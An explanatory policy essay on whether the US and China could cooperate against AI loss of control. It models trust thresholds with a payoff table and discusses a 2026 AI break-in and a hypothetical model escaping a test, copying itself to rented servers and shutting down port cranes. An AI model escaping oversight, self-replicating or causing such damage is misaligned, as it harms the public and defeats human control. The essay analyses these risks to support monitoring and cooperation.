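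His officials seem more concerned than he is. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren cite a Wall Street Journal profile of Bessent that described a standing effort within the administration to monitor risks ranging from runaway systems to catastrophic misuse. Bessent said in his November speech that the need to manage new risks would grow as the technology advanced, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026).

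Both governments have also taken limited action. China's rules require developers of AI agents to be able to detect and stop improper behaviour. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable for a time, as MacCarthy and Schonander describe. But restricting foreign access is a response to misuse and rivalry more than to the risk that a model will escape. Leaders who shared the scientists' fear would probably tell their leading companies to stop building stronger models, and neither government has done so.

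### How fear changes the trust threshold

In the earlier made-up example, a state had to be about 86% sure of its partner before joining in enforcement. The table shows how that threshold changes as the state fears more things.

| What the state fears | Both enforce (R) | It cheats alone (T) | Both cheat (P) | It enforces alone (S) | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss of control | 4 | 3 | 0 | −6 | 0.86 |
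| Third parties' projects | 4 | 3 | −4 | −6 | 0.67 |
| Third parties' projects and its partner's secret project | 4 | 3 | −4 | −10 | 0.86 |
| All of these and its own secret project | 4 | −2 | −4 | −10 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the state believes that third parties will build something dangerous if nobody polices them. This makes doing nothing worse, so the state has less to lose by trying to enforce, and the threshold falls to 0.67. People who hope a common danger will unite rivals usually have this effect in mind.

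That effect is cancelled in the third row, where the state also fears what its partner might build in secret while it holds back its own labs. This makes enforcing alone much worse, so the threshold returns to 0.86. Cheating stops being attractive only in the last row, where the state expects its own secret project to go wrong too, and the threshold falls to 0.50.

The third row assumes that a partner's secret project hurts a state more if the state has no advanced AI of its own. This is reasonable if the partner might use the system as a weapon. But if the system is likely to escape and harm everyone, the state suffers just as much whether or not it has cheated too. P would then also fall by 4, to −8, and the threshold would stay at 0.67. So a government can join more easily if it fears that its rival will lose control of AI than if it fears that its rival will keep control and use AI as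 a weapon.

By the same reasoning, a state that fears its own secret project should also fear it when both sides cheat. If P in the last row fell by 5 along with T, to −9, the threshold would be only about 0.14, so fear of one's own labs does the most to reduce the trust needed.

A government also has to judge how frightened its partner is. Suppose China thinks a frightened American government would be 90% likely to enforce, and an unworried one 30% likely. If China sees a 40% chance that Washington is frightened, it expects enforcement with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, just above the threshold of 0.50. If it sees only a 20% chance, the probability falls to 0.42 and China should stay out. When Trump calls the danger exaggerated, he may discourage Beijing from joining, even if his officials disagree.

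### Why they would look at each other first

Neither government seems to fit the last row yet. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders probably believe that they have their own labs under control and that the greatest danger is an American lab rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was treating a Chinese lead as a bigger danger than anything American labs might build.

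The models in the 2026 break-ins all came from American or Chinese companies, which also have the most capable models. A leader who became seriously afraid of losing control would therefore want to know what OpenAI or Moonshot was testing before asking about a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The Chinese state broadcaster made a similar demand in its post before the September talks. It said that if the United States wanted to talk about rules, it had to prove that the rules bound its own companies, and that it should put companies like Anthropic through outside audits. American states have started to do some of this. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

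Fear of losing control is thus more likely to lead first to talks about restraint than to joint action against others. Those talks could still help joint enforcement later, because if the leading American and Chinese labs stopped, the next most advanced project would belong to someone else, and both governments would have a stronger reason to watch it.

Open-weight models could make third parties dangerous sooner, because a company far from the frontier could still lose control of a capable model. For example, a careless company could give Kimi K3 tools and internet access.

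### Would a major accident unite them?

The July break-in was a small test of how the two countries would react. It killed nobody, and both the attacker and the victim were American companies. Yet within days of OpenAI's admission, Zhong published a commentary, under a headline about who would take the blame, that cited the accident as proof that the American market-led approach neglected safety. Guangming Daily reported that a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had blocked the attack. According to the Straits Times article, Hugging Face used the model to analyse the break-in because more tightly restricted American models were less useful.

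The shock also seems to have encouraged cooperation. The Center for American Progress thought the shock had helped leaders on both sides see a reason to talk, and two months later Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel. They might have done so anyway, because they had been planning AI talks since May.

A larger accident that crossed a border would be much harder to handle. Suppose an American model escaped from a test, copied itself onto rented servers in Singapore and shut down the cranes at a Chinese port. Chinese investigators would first see an attack from Singapore. They might need weeks to trace it to an American company, which might not yet know that its model had escaped. OpenAI took several days to come forward in July, which could be too long during a crisis between the two countries.

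Shao Pengming of Shenzhen Technology University explained to Guangming Daily why such a case could turn into a confrontation. Existing rules don't settle whether the developer, the tester or the user is responsible. Investigators can often infer a human hacker's intentions, but they would struggle to tell an accident from sabotage when an AI system may have acted without clear instructions from anyone. Even if the company called the incident a failed test, the country harmed might treat it as a threat to its security.

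A government that had attacked the port on purpose could also exploit this confusion by claiming that a model had escaped, and a government that honestly reported an escape might not be believed. A warning before the cranes stopped would be more convincing, because an attacker who sent one would lose the advantage of surprise. The company could also hand over the test instructions and records of what the model did, though these might reveal how to repeat the attack.

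Where an accident started and whom it hurt would probably matter as much as its size. If American and Chinese models escaped within weeks of each other and each did damage only in its own country, neither government could easily claim that its own labs were safe. That would move both governments towards the last row of the table. If a model from one country killed people in the other, the injured country's government would face strong pressure to retaliate, and blame could outweigh the shared fear, as it did during COVID-19.

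An accident at a third party's data centre would do the most to encourage joint enforcement, since both governments would want to prevent another. But Washington might blame the Chinese model running there, while Beijing might blame the American company that supplied the chips. A near miss that embarrassed both countries would probably help more than a disaster, although leaders might forget it sooner.

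### What could they do together now?

The present level of fear could be enough to support cooperation that would do little harm if the partner turned out to be insincere. Hu proposes that countries share their experience of testing models and handling incidents, and explore joint evaluations. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly suggest exchanging techniques for keeping models inside safe environments. They want a "parallel" process in which neither country's safety measures depend on the other's, so neither has to worry about the other breaking a promise.

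The first exchange could be about the Hugging Face break-in. The Center for American Progress proposes that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on it and take questions. Chinese engineers could describe their own institute's tests in return. Each country could then run the same escape test on its own models and compare the results. Britain's institute, which has already tested models from both countries, could repeat some of the tests in case a government lied about its scores. The engineers would have to choose the test carefully, because a detailed account of how a model broke out could teach the other side how to attack.

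The two governments could also agree on warning signs of a loss of control, such as a model copying itself to an outside server. Kelly's institute has adapted methods that intelligence agencies use to spot a coming crisis, so that officials might notice a loss of control early. A shared list of signs would help the governments decide which incidents to raise through the new channel.

The Center for American Progress also wants both countries to publish their research on alignment and control, which is about making AI systems do what people intend and stopping them when they don't. It argues that the United States might benefit from publishing some of its research even if China published nothing, because Chinese companies could use it to make their models safer. Companies might resist if the same research helped competitors build better products.

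Shutting down escaped models would come closest to joint enforcement. If either government found an AI agent with no known owner running on rented servers in a third country, it could alert the other, and both could ask the cloud company to save the records and shut the agent down. Neither would have to act against a friendly country, and each would see how quickly the other responded. Each would learn much less about what the other would do if the model belonged to a friendly country's army.
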